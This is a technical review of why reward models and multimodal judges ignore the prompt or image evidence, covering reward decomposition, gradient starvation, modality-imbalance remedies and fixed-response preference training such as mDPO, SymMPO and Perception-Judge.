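Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that a reward model can neglect the prompt (the user's request). They measured the gap between the scores that QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model for ordinary chat, gave to preferred and rejected responses. When they replaced the prompt with random prompts from the same dataset, the gaps stayed centred on their original values. Neither response answers a random prompt, so the gaps should have shrunk if the scores depended on relevance.

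Reward models learn to score without the evidence because each pair of responses in their training data normally appears with only one prompt. The loss therefore never requires the model to change which response it prefers when the prompt changes.

Mao and colleagues split the reward for response y to prompt x into two parts:

r(x, y) = r1(x, y) + r2(y)

The prompt-free reward r2 depends only on the response, for example on its length or polish. The prompt-related reward r1 is the rest. For two responses, the quantity of interest is the prompt-free gap, d = r2(y1) − r2(y2). To find it, they score the same two responses under many prompts and choose d so that, once it has been subtracted, the model has no preference on average:

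average over prompts of σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − d) = ½

The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a computer can find d by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. This requires no additional model.

Suppose two reward models both give a gap of 3.0 under the original prompt, and we try one other prompt with equal weight.

| Reward model | Gap, original prompt | Gap, other prompt | Prompt-free gap, d | Prompt-related gap, original prompt |
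|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The two models have the same training loss on this pair, but A's preference comes almost entirely from the responses and B's from how well those responses fit the prompt.

With two equally weighted prompts, d is the average gap. With more prompts, d can be very different from the average. If the gap is −1 under nine prompts and 1,000 under a tenth, the average is 99.1, which suggests an overwhelming general preference for the first response. The equation gives d ≈ −0.78, a mild preference for the second response, which agrees with nine of the ten prompts. Mao and colleagues average preferences instead of scores because scores under different prompts have no common scale.

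Ideally, each prompt would be weighted by the probability that it produced the two responses. Nobody can calculate that for most public datasets, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. The result depends on the weight they choose. If the original prompt had all the weight, d would equal the whole gap and every preference would appear independent of the prompt.

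The method updates the reward model on pairs where d is small or negative, and puts the others back to be tried again later, up to a fixed limit. When d is negative, the model's general preference is for the rejected response, so training on that pair counteracts the bias. When d is large and positive, the general preference already gives the right answer, and training on the pair would strengthen that preference.

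Mao and colleagues first tried this on a dataset they built with a known fault, in which the preferred response was longer in 80% of the pairs. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on it. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with the new method.

In a second test, Mao and colleagues copied half the pairs in a dataset, reversed the labels on the copies, and added an instruction to each copy that justified the reversal, such as a request for the shortest possible response. A model that used the instructions could learn from both versions. Ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4% on RewardBench, the new method 51.6%, and ordinary training on the original pairs alone 52.0%. The new method therefore recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but they say it did this by giving priority to the original pairs, so the result doesn't show that the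 model learned to follow the added instructions.

They then used 300,000 pairs from ordinary preference data and compared their method with RRM, which adds deliberately mismatched prompts and responses to the training set. The last row of the table comes from a reward model trained on a different dataset. It shows how often, after adjusting for length, the response chosen from 32 candidates won a comparison on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

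| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench accuracy, Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Best-of-32 win rate, Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

These are large improvements for a method that only changes the order and frequency of the training pairs. But for the models trained on ordinary data, Mao and colleagues report only benchmark scores. They don't report repeating the prompt swap, so it is unclear how much more those models depend on the prompt. They also acknowledge that real rewards may not be a simple sum of two parts, so they use the split only to select training pairs and don't use r1 as a score.

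This method and the text-only twin both hold back pairs that a model can rank without the relevant input. The twin shows what a model could learn without that input, while the prompt-free gap shows what the current model does when the input changes. The same calculation would work for images if we kept the question and both responses fixed, varied the picture, and solved for an image-free gap. This gap would measure the part of a preference that does not depend on the picture.

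In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the response probably has little to do with the prompt, and the reward model learns to give it a lower score. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

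The decoder can tell whether a response is on topic, but not whether it is good. It chose an original response over a padded or flattering rewrite up to 87.7% of the time, but chose preferred responses over rejected ones only about half the time. A refusal of a dangerous request can also look off topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the signal off when it disagrees too strongly with the human label.

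*RMGAP* is designed so that the best response depends on the prompt, unlike the benchmarks behind these accuracy figures. It starts with four responses in different styles and has a language model write a separate prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response is the best choice. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time, so it would put the right one first for only one prompt in four.

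## Why does training favour the input that is easier to learn from?

A reward model could learn to use both the wording of the responses and the image. But it learns less from pairs it already ranks well, so a pattern it picks up early leaves less signal for learning others later.

For one preference pair, let the margin m be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). Training adjusts each weight in the model according to the gradient of the loss, and by the chain rule the gradient for a weight θ is

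gradient = −σ(−m) × (change in m per unit change in θ)

The first factor is the same for every weight, because it depends only on how well the model already ranks the pair. The second factor varies from weight to weight.

| Margin m | Probability given to the human choice | σ(−m) | Compared with m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 1.8 times as large |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | the same |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | about a quarter |
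| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | about 1/28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | about 1/200 |

If the wording alone gives a margin of 4, the weights that compare each response with the image receive about 1/28 of the signal they would have received at the start of training, even when the image is perfectly informative.

Pairs with misleading wording have the opposite effect, because their margin is negative and their factor is close to 1. Suppose a textual pattern points to the right response in a share p of the pairs and to the wrong one in the rest. A model that uses only this pattern settles at a margin of log(p / (1 − p)), where it assigns probability p to the response the pattern favours. The factor is then 1 − p on the pairs the model gets right and p on those it gets wrong, so the average is 2p(1 − p).

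- If the pattern is right on 85% of pairs, the average is 0.255, about half the initial 0.5.
- At 95%, it is 0.095, about a fifth.
- At 99.5%, it is 0.010, about a fiftieth.

The first and last figures are roughly the accuracies of the text-only reward models that Li and colleagues trained on VLFeedback and POVID. Their ordinary model did far worse on new data when trained on POVID than when trained on VLFeedback, as this calculation would suggest, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

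### What the calculation leaves out

The factor σ(−m) reduces the signal for the text weights and the image weights by the same proportion, so it explains why learning slows down but not why the model ends up making less use of the image. That also requires the model to have learned more from the text by the time learning slows.

In a simple model, the judge's margin is 2a + b, where a is the weight on a textual cue, b is the weight on a comparison with the image, and both start at zero. The textual cue is twice as strong, so a grows twice as fast as b and the text contributes four times as much to the margin as the image does. When the margin reaches 4, 3.2 of it comes from the text and 0.8 from the image. If a new image reverses the comparison, the margin falls only to 2.4 and the ranking stays the same, so the judge fails the swap test even though it has learned something from the image.

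More training doesn't help in this example. At a margin of 8, the text contributes 6.4 and the image 1.6, so the swap still fails. Getting from 4 to 8 also takes about 50 times as long as reaching 4, because the steps keep shrinking.

The image's contribution need not vanish with unlimited training. If a linear model without other constraints can rank every training pair correctly, endless training leads to the weights with the widest margin for their size, and these can give the image a substantial role. Developers stop training long before that limit, so the order in which a model learns things still matters.

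The choice of optimiser matters too. Developers usually train large models with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This largely cancels a uniform 28-fold reduction. In the example above, Adam would also make a and b grow at about the same speed, so the text would contribute twice as much as the image instead of four times as much, but the swap would still fail.

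### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for when a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory to strong and weak features. It assumes a task with two classes and a very wide network, whose output is almost linear in its weights during training. The loss is the same function of the margin as in Bradley-Terry, plus a penalty on large weights (weight decay). The two features differ in strength, and the same training examples contain some of each.

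Under these assumptions, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Weight decay gives the loss a finite minimum, and the theorem describes the network at that minimum, so longer training doesn't remove the effect.

A slight change in the data can make a network ignore an input it would otherwise use. In a small experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane, and at first it used both horizontal and vertical position. When the classes were moved slightly apart, so that horizontal position alone could separate them by a narrow gap, the network ignored vertical position. Training for longer, switching to Adam and adding standard forms of regularisation didn't change this.

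*Gradient Starvation* proposes penalising large outputs instead of large weights, which limits how confident the network can become from one feature. In one test, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Colour predicted the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and a quarter of the labels were noise, so a network that relied on shape could reach at most 75%. The network scored 23.7% on the test images with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%.

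The penalised network still used colour. On blank coloured images, both it and the ordinary network were right only 9.4% of the time, because they relied on colour and it indicated the wrong digit. But the penalised network made less confident predictions from colour, so a digit's shape could outweigh it. For a reward model, the corresponding goal would be to stop the wording from producing a margin too large for the image to reverse. The result is somewhat optimistic because the experiment used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty.

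### Two encoders trained together

Research on modality imbalance addresses a similar question about whole inputs. It mostly covers classifiers that have a separate encoder for each input. An encoder is a network that turns an image, sound or text into a list of numbers, and the classifier combines these lists to predict a label.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, trained networks with two branches that exchange information at several layers. To measure how much one branch gains from the other input, they replaced the information arriving from the other branch with its average over the training data. If A is the branch's accuracy before the replacement and A′ its accuracy afterwards, then

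conditional utilisation rate = (A − A′) / A

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without the colour information.

Their greedy learner hypothesis is that such a network comes to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest, and then stops learning from the other. To test it, they trained 27 to 80 networks on each of three tasks with different learning rates and random starting weights. Many of the networks relied heavily on one input, and on average they favoured the same one. When the two inputs were identical, the networks favoured neither on average. A measure of how fast each part of the network was changing showed the same pattern, which supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove that speed is the cause.

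Wu and colleagues added a regularisation penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and the gap between the two utilisation rates grew as the penalty increased. Using an input requires non-zero weights, so the penalty favours dropping an input the network can do without.

### Why a small lead grows

Deep linear networks are the simplest setting in which one input holds back learning from another. These networks have several layers but no nonlinear steps, so they compute a weighted sum of their inputs. If the inputs have separate layers, each input's overall weight is a product such as u × v. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so when both start near zero they grow slowly at first and then exponentially.

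The network's reliance on an input grows faster the more strongly that input correlates with the remaining error. Suppose text, image and target are scaled to unit variance, text and image have correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with the target and 0.5 with each other, and training minimises squared error. The network learns to use the text first. Once it has fitted the text, the image's covariance with the remaining error is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so reliance on the image grows at a third of its initial rate. The network therefore uses only the text for a while, and for longer if it combines its inputs in a later layer. If it can fit the whole training set from the text alone, no error remains and it may never learn to use the image.

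A network that combines the inputs in its first layer has no such period, because the shared later layers amplify both inputs together. The starting weights also affect how long the period lasts, according to *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (Vo, Fayek and Nguyen, 2026).

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for nonlinear networks. The network has a one-layer encoder for each of two inputs and adds the encoders' outputs. Every class has its own feature in each input. Either input is usually enough to identify the class, but in a small share of examples the signal in one of them is too weak.

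Early in training, a learned feature grows at a rate proportional to its current strength raised to a power of two or more, so a small lead widens. If the power is two and one feature starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010, the second has only reached about 0.10 by the time the first reaches 1, and a 10% lead has become tenfold. Once the leading feature has reduced the loss, the other barely grows for the rest of training.

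For each class, the network therefore tends to learn the feature from only one input. It still makes no errors on the training data, but its test error is roughly

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

where p is the chance that an input wins and μ is the share of examples in which that input is too weak. Suppose the first input is too weak in 2% of examples and wins 70% of the time, and the second is too weak in 6% and wins 30%. The error is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%, worse than the 2% from training on the first input alone. A network that used both well would fail mainly when both were weak.

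In this theory, the random starting weights partly determine which input training favours, so training sometimes favours the one with the weaker signal. Huang and colleagues also trained a product classifier on pictures and text together. Its image encoder had zero accuracy on some classes, such as "fabric", for which an image-only model had been moderately accurate.

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025), a more recent theoretical paper, attributes the loss of an input to neurons that respond to features from several inputs at once, combined with networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. Training the neglected encoder to imitate the stronger one can counteract this loss, which suggests that unequal learning speeds aren't the only cause.

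### Slowing one input or helping the other

Several methods balance the inputs by adjusting gradients. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022) estimates how much each input contributes to the correct prediction and reduces the gradient for the leading input's encoder. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also randomly drops the leading input's features. *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) changes the gradient's size and also pulls its direction towards an average of the gradients that each input would produce alone.

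*MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) changes the learning rates instead. Its network produces one output from both inputs and one from each encoder alone, and each of the three outputs has its own loss. After every pass through the training data, the method does the following.

1. Measure the accuracy of all three outputs on validation data.
2. For each input, compute a utilisation rate: the accuracy with both inputs minus the accuracy with only the other one, divided by the accuracy with both.
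3. If the two rates differ by no more than a chosen threshold, or both are negative, train both encoders at the normal learning rate.
4. Otherwise, multiply the learning rate of the input with the higher rate by a chosen factor, such as 0.5, for the next pass.

Suppose the accuracy is 62.6% with audio and video, 58.2% with audio alone and 26.6% with video alone. The rate for audio is (62.6 − 26.6) / 62.6 = 0.58, and the rate for video is (62.6 − 58.2) / 62.6 = 0.07. With a threshold of 0.2, the method would slow the audio encoder.

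Those accuracies come from an ordinary network trained on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which actors speak with one of six emotions. The table shows test accuracy for networks that concatenate the two encoders' outputs.

| Training method | Both inputs | Audio output | Video output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 62.6% | 58.2% | 26.6% |
| On-the-fly gradient modulation | 63.9% | 57.9% | 34.6% |
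| Gradient modulation with added noise | 70.4% | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| Separately weighted loss for each input | 71.8% | 58.4% | 56.2% |
| MILES | 75.1% | 59.9% | 60.8% |

Networks trained on a single input reached 61.9% with audio and 60.7% with video, so the video was almost as informative as the audio. But the video encoder reached only 26.6% after ordinary joint training. On the other three datasets, where the ordinary network had little room to improve or one input was much more informative than the other, MILES improved the combined result by only 1.4 to 1.8 points.

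Much of the benefit of MILES may come from giving each encoder its own loss. On a dataset of spoken labels and pictures, the picture encoder reached 29.8% with ordinary training and 75.1% with MILES. It still reached 57.7% with MILES without its learning-rate adjustment.

Wu and colleagues' balancing method adds training steps for the input that the network is learning from more slowly. On a synthetic task, it raised accuracy from 45% to 91%. On front and back views of 3D computer models of objects, it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.4%, but choosing the extra steps at random did equally well.

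In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) change the starting weights by training each encoder alone before combining them. While the encoders train separately, a controller pauses the one that is ahead and checks for when the information available only from combining the inputs begins to decline. Under assumptions like Huang and colleagues', a balanced start improves the bound on test error from order 1/K to order 1/K², where K is the number of classes.

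Accuracy on CREMA-D rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method tested, a lead of about 27 clips in a test set of 744. A simpler experiment shows that most of the gain comes from lengthening the video encoder's first stage of training. With the audio encoder trained alone for 5 passes, extending that stage from 1 pass to 100 raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. Pausing the leading encoder did no better than not pausing it, even at the best setting. Giving the input that is slower to learn from a head start seems to matter more than keeping the two exactly balanced.

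Vo and colleagues (November 2026) instead amplify the gradient for the weaker encoder. They argue that earlier attempts to do this failed because they measured weakness from the joint loss, which mostly reflects the stronger input. Their method measures it from the accuracy of a small classifier trained on each encoder's output, without letting the classifier affect the encoder. On CREMA-D, joint training scored 61.6%, gradient modulation with noise scored 69.1%, and combining that with their method scored 71.5%. On two sentiment datasets where the text alone is nearly enough to predict the label, the combination did no better than the strongest earlier method. This result is less encouraging for judges, because their training labels are also often predictable from text.

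The boost also depends on which encoder is weaker, but hardly on how much weaker it is. With two inputs, the formula divides the accuracy gap by the sum of that gap and a tiny constant, so a gap of 1 point produces almost the same boost as a gap of 30.

Other methods change the sampling, for instance by repeating the examples on which one input contributes least, or by weighting pairs by the loss of a text-only twin. Balancing how many examples of each kind of input a model sees addresses a different problem, which is having too few examples of one kind. *ProGuard* (2025), which trains a safety judge on texts, images and combinations of the two, found that the judge failed almost completely on images when they were scarce in training. Modality imbalance can occur even when every training example includes an image.

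### An image alone can't rank two responses

All of this theory assumes that each input predicts the label to some extent by itself. Audio and video can each reveal an emotion, but a photograph helps a judge decide which response is better only in combination with the text.

This breaks several of the balancing methods. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs with both inputs, 75% with text alone and 50% with the image alone. MILES would give the text a rate of 0.38 and the image a rate of 0.06, and would slow the text. If the judge learned to use the image perfectly and reached 100%, the rates would be 0.50 and 0.25. The difference would still exceed 0.2, so MILES would keep slowing the text needlessly. Vo and colleagues' small classifier would always score at chance on the image. Training an image encoder by itself on preference labels couldn't give it a head start either, so the head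 start would have to come from another task, or from pairs where the text alone doesn't show which response is better.

The same fact makes the underlying problem worse for judges. A textual pattern is visible in the responses, whereas to use the image, a judge has to find the relevant claim, locate the relevant part of the picture and compare the two. A model trained from scratch would learn the pattern much sooner than it would learn to use the image.

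Reward models, however, start from pretrained models. A model such as InternVL2-8B can already describe images and answer questions about them before developers add a scoring layer, so random starting weights in the encoders can't determine which input the reward model learns to rely on. The text and image also pass through many of the same layers, so there is no separate text encoder whose training could be slowed. The Bradley-Terry calculation still applies to any reward model trained with that loss, but fine-tuning may only need to connect an existing skill to the score.

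Pretraining may itself favour text. Large vision-language models tend to rely too much on text, and *Modal Aphasia* (2025) distinguishes this tendency from the imbalance in jointly trained classifiers, though researchers use the same name for both. *When Language Overrules* (2025) reviews two explanations for the tendency. One is that text is denser in information than raw images, which creates shortcuts. The other is that most of these models attach an image encoder to a language model trained on far more data.

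*Pareto LoRA* (2026) measured gradients while fine-tuning large models that produce both text and images. The text gradients were larger in most layers of the language model, but the balance varied with the task, the layer and the stage of training, so a fixed weight on the image loss couldn't correct the imbalance. This is indirect evidence about judges, because these models produced text and images as outputs, with a separate loss for each, while a reward model takes both as inputs and has one loss.

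Prompted judges have no Bradley-Terry training on the judging task, but pretraining has a similar effect. When a language model learns to predict the next word, the gradient on the correct word's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the earlier text in a caption about a banana already makes "yellow" 98% likely, the gradient is only 0.02, so the model can learn very little from the picture. This could explain a general preference for text, though it doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro reacted so differently to black images.

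When the evidence is a reference answer or a retrieved document, all the input is text and the model has no second encoder. Gradient starvation could still apply, because it concerns features rather than kinds of input. For example, preferring substantive answers could be much easier to learn than checking whether a document contains the answer.

Rewarding the right behaviour directly may not solve the problem either. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tried six variants of reinforcement learning to stop models that take images and sound from using one in place of the other, but none removed the shortcut. One reward, given by a judge, weighted descriptions of what the model saw and heard equally, but the judge granted the visual part about three times as often, so training favoured the image. Another proposed reward required the answer to change when the relevant input was swapped and to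 stay the same when the other input was swapped. A check before training showed that the model would never earn this reward, so it could not have learned anything from it.

### What reward models have been tested for

The theory makes several predictions that researchers can check on reward models.

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reward models do badly where the wording misleads, even with the image | Li and colleagues found this with their text-only twin |
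| Giving more weight to pairs the text can't settle improves results on new data | Li and colleagues found this with their reweighting |
| Reward models learn the textual pattern first, and the signal from the image then fades | Li and colleagues' comparisons were of finished models, so they don't show the order of learning |
| Slowing the text or giving the image a head start helps | Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout and Tang and colleagues tested this on classifiers, not reward models |

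The first two results fit the theory, but they would also fit any account in which reward models learn textual shortcuts. The third prediction is more specific, and researchers could test it by saving a reward model at intervals during training and running a swap test on each copy. If learning from the wording leaves little training signal for learning from the image, the effect of the swap should level off once the text produces a large margin. The effect should keep growing in a second model trained first on pairs that can't be ranked from the text alone, then on ordinary pairs.

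## Can training and grading be arranged so that ignoring the evidence does not pay?

A reward model can neglect its evidence when the wording of two responses gives away the label. Reweighting favours the pairs that the text can't settle. Developers can also build pairs that the text can never settle, by putting the same response on both sides and changing only the evidence. Suppose response y to task x is true given evidence e and false given evidence e′. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

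loss = −log σ(r(x, y, e) − r(x, y, e′))

When the two sides of a comparison differ only in the evidence, a reward model that ignores the evidence gives both the same score. Its margin is zero, its loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and it can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. Length, polish, tone and other textual patterns add the same amount to both scores, so they can't produce a margin or weaken the training signal. The loss can fall only if the score starts to depend on the evidence.

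For example, a photograph shows three cups on a table, and the response is "There are three cups on the table." If an image editor removes one cup, the reward model should score the response lower, but nothing in the response's wording indicates the error.

A loss that stays at 0.69 can also mean that the images never reached the model. This fault can go unnoticed in ordinary preference training, because reward models trained and tested without images were only 1.2 points less accurate on average.

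The same idea works for text. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced a fact-checking dataset that pairs each claim with two contrasting passages. A classifier that saw only the claims scored 50% on the part drawn from real data, compared with 61.7% on an earlier dataset. RAGferee's pairs make style a poor guide to the label but, by contrast, don't hold the response fixed.

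### Shortcuts in the image

Fixing the response closes one shortcut and opens another. Write the score as a sum of three parts:

r(x, y, e) = a(x, y) + b(e) + c(x, y, e)

Here *a* depends only on the text, *b* only on the evidence, and *c* on whether the two agree. In an ordinary pair, *b* cancels and the model can exploit *a*. In a fixed-response pair, *a* cancels and the model can exploit *b*, for instance by giving a low score to any picture that looks edited.

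A second response, "There are two cups on the table", exposes this. The table gives the scores of three imaginary reward models.

| Reward model | Original photo, "three" | Edited photo, "three" | Original photo, "two" | Edited photo, "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dislikes edited photos | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compares image and response | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With "three" alone, the second model looks as good as the third. With "two", the edited photo is the right choice, and the second model gets it wrong. A preference that depends only on the image gives a margin of d on one pair and −d on the other. The combined loss, −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), is lowest at d = 0, so such a preference never lowers the loss.

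If a model rewrote the second response and an editor made the second image, both may carry traces of their origin, and a reward model could still learn to match altered text with altered pictures. Using two real photographs avoids this. Another option is to pass the original photograph through the same editor with an instruction to change nothing.

Editing leaves traces in images, but general models may not exploit them easily. *EditTrack* (2025) describes a purpose-built detector that accurately recognises AI-edited images when it also has the original. A prompted Qwen model caught only about 10% of the edits, and fine-tuning general models didn't make them reliable. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measured how editing 500 pictures affected Qwen3.5-9B's answers about whether they supported a statement. Under one of two ways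 of prompting, removing an object moved about 0.096 of the probability between answers on average, and an edit meant to change nothing moved 0.035. Traces of editing could therefore account for about a third of the apparent effect of removing an object.

### From cropped images to edited ones

The best-known early use of fixed-response pairs trained models that answer questions, not judges. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains such a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the model's own probabilities as a reward:

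r(x, y, e) = β log [π(y | x, e) / π₀(y | x, e)] + β log Z(x, e)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of that model from before training, β is a scaling factor, and Z depends on the task and the image but not on the response.

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, and perhaps slightly better, on MMHalBench, a test of invented content. They concluded that the model was learning preferences about wording from direct preference optimization (DPO).

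Their remedy adds two terms to the ordinary DPO loss. The first is the fixed-response loss, with the original photograph as e and a random crop covering less than 20% of it as e′. The second, called an anchor, pushes the model to make the preferred response more likely than it was before training. Without an anchor, DPO can make both responses less likely while widening the gap between them.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench score, 0 to 6 | Responses with invented content | Responses naming absent objects (Object HalBench) |
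|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

For Bunny, adding only the image pairs to DPO raised the score from 2.28 to 2.50, and adding only the anchor raised it to 2.36. Adding both raised it to 2.96, a gain more than twice the sum of the separate gains. About half of that gain came from questions with a false premise about the picture, one of eight question types, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Bunny may invent less content partly because it says less. On another benchmark, its responses covered 74.1% of the objects in the pictures after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO.

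When Wang and colleagues used a random image as the rejected image, 40.7% of responses named absent objects, compared with 27.0% when they used a crop. A random image is too easy to tell apart from the right one. But a crop mostly removes evidence without contradicting the response, so these pairs resemble a removal test more than a swap test. A crop may also be recognisable as a crop, which would again allow the image-only shortcut.

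Later work changed both the pairs and the loss. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses several rejected images for each response. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that mDPO's loss is mathematically incomplete. The normalizing term Z cancels when the loss compares two responses to one image, but it differs between two images, and mDPO drops the difference, which nobody can compute. This objection doesn't apply to reward models that output a score directly, because they have no Z.

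SymMPO finds a second photograph similar to the first and writes a correct response for each. The model is trained to prefer the response that matches the photograph it is given. A model that judges by wording alone prefers the same response both times, so it is wrong for one of the photographs. The method also penalises the squared difference between the two margins, where a margin is how strongly the model favours the correct response over the other. If wording alone gives margins of d and −d, this penalty is 4d², so it pushes d directly towards zero.

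Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, criticise the images. Earlier methods often took the second picture from a database or an image generator, and the pictures then differed in lighting, background and style. Their pipeline makes one local change instead:

1. A vision-language model plans an edit, for example one that makes a false detail in the rejected response true.
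2. The pipeline minimally rewrites the correct response to match the planned edit.
3. An image editor makes the change in the picture.
4. The vision-language model checks the result and discards failures.

This produced 19,453 examples, with a success rate of 91%. On a standard measure of image similarity, where identical pictures score 100, edited images averaged 94.7 against the originals and generated images averaged 72.9. Models ranked the edited pairs less accurately during training, which is consistent with the easy cues being gone.

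With the IC-VCO loss, the model receives both pictures at once and an instruction to answer about the first or the second. Both responses then share the same input, so Z cancels. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter models. The SymMPO scores come from a reduced version that needs fewer labels.

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT, generated images | LLaVA-NeXT, edited images | LLaVA-OneVision, generated images | LLaVA-OneVision, edited images |
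|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| mDPO | 61.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| SymMPO | 61.5 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| IC-VCO | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

Edited images helped every method, but by at most 1.1 points. On LLaVA-OneVision, ordinary DPO with edited data came within 0.2 points of mDPO and SymMPO, so the data mattered about as much as the loss function. On LLaVA-NeXT, the loss function clearly mattered more.

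The models improved mostly on what differed within the pairs. Only 828 of the edits changed a relation between objects, such as their positions. With edited data, IC-VCO lowered LLaVA-NeXT's relations score on one benchmark from 74.5 to 70.5, but raised its scores on attributes and on which objects are present.

Preference pairs that always favour the same source cause a different problem, because the model can learn to distrust the other source instead of weighing the two. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested a model on conflicting text and images, and it mostly followed whichever came last. The model was then trained with DPO on 1,834 pairs to prefer the factual answer to one supported by a misleading image. After training, it followed the image less when the image came last but followed the text even more when the text came last, which suggests that it had learned to distrust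 images.

### Ranking responses by planted errors

Park and colleagues trained a judge, Perception-Judge, with the opposite arrangement, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They keep the image fixed and plant errors in the responses. For each question they take a correct response, a version with a false visual detail but intact reasoning, and a version with a false detail and faulty reasoning. The judge must rank them in that order. The reward depends on how many of the three pairwise comparisons it gets right:

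| Correct comparisons | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 |

A judge can still get a fairly high reward under this scheme without looking at the image. It can use the text alone to rank the response with faulty reasoning last, then guess the order of the other two. Its reward is then 1 or 2/3 with equal probability, an average of 0.83, so looking at the image adds at most 0.17.

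The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes up for this. It samples several verdicts on the same input, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by their standard deviation. Once every sampled verdict puts the worst response last, their rewards differ only because of the visual detail, and the division makes rewards of 1 and 2/3 count as much as rewards of 1 and 0. So the signal from the image doesn't fade after the judge has learned to put the worst response last, whereas it does under the Bradley-Terry loss.

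Training on about 3,000 examples reduced the judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3% on pairs that differ only in a visual detail. Cases where the judge detected the detail but failed to weigh it fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and cases where it missed the detail fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. The test used the same kind of planted error as the training, so the improvement might be smaller for errors that occur naturally.

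Agreement with human graders improved too, but mostly for another reason. With 10,000 training examples in each case, the results were:

| Training data and reward | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 | 64.1% |
| Planted errors, judged in pairs | 0.458 | 64.4% |
| Planted errors, ranked in threes | 0.476 | 64.8% |

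Ordinary pairs accounted for more than two thirds of each gain. The benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, is poorly suited to showing the benefit of using the image, because text alone predicts many of its labels. Park and colleagues describe their judge as comparable to GPT-4o at scoring single responses, but the overall figures were not calculated in the same way. The plain average over the benchmark's 14 tasks is 0.44 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter Perception-Judge.

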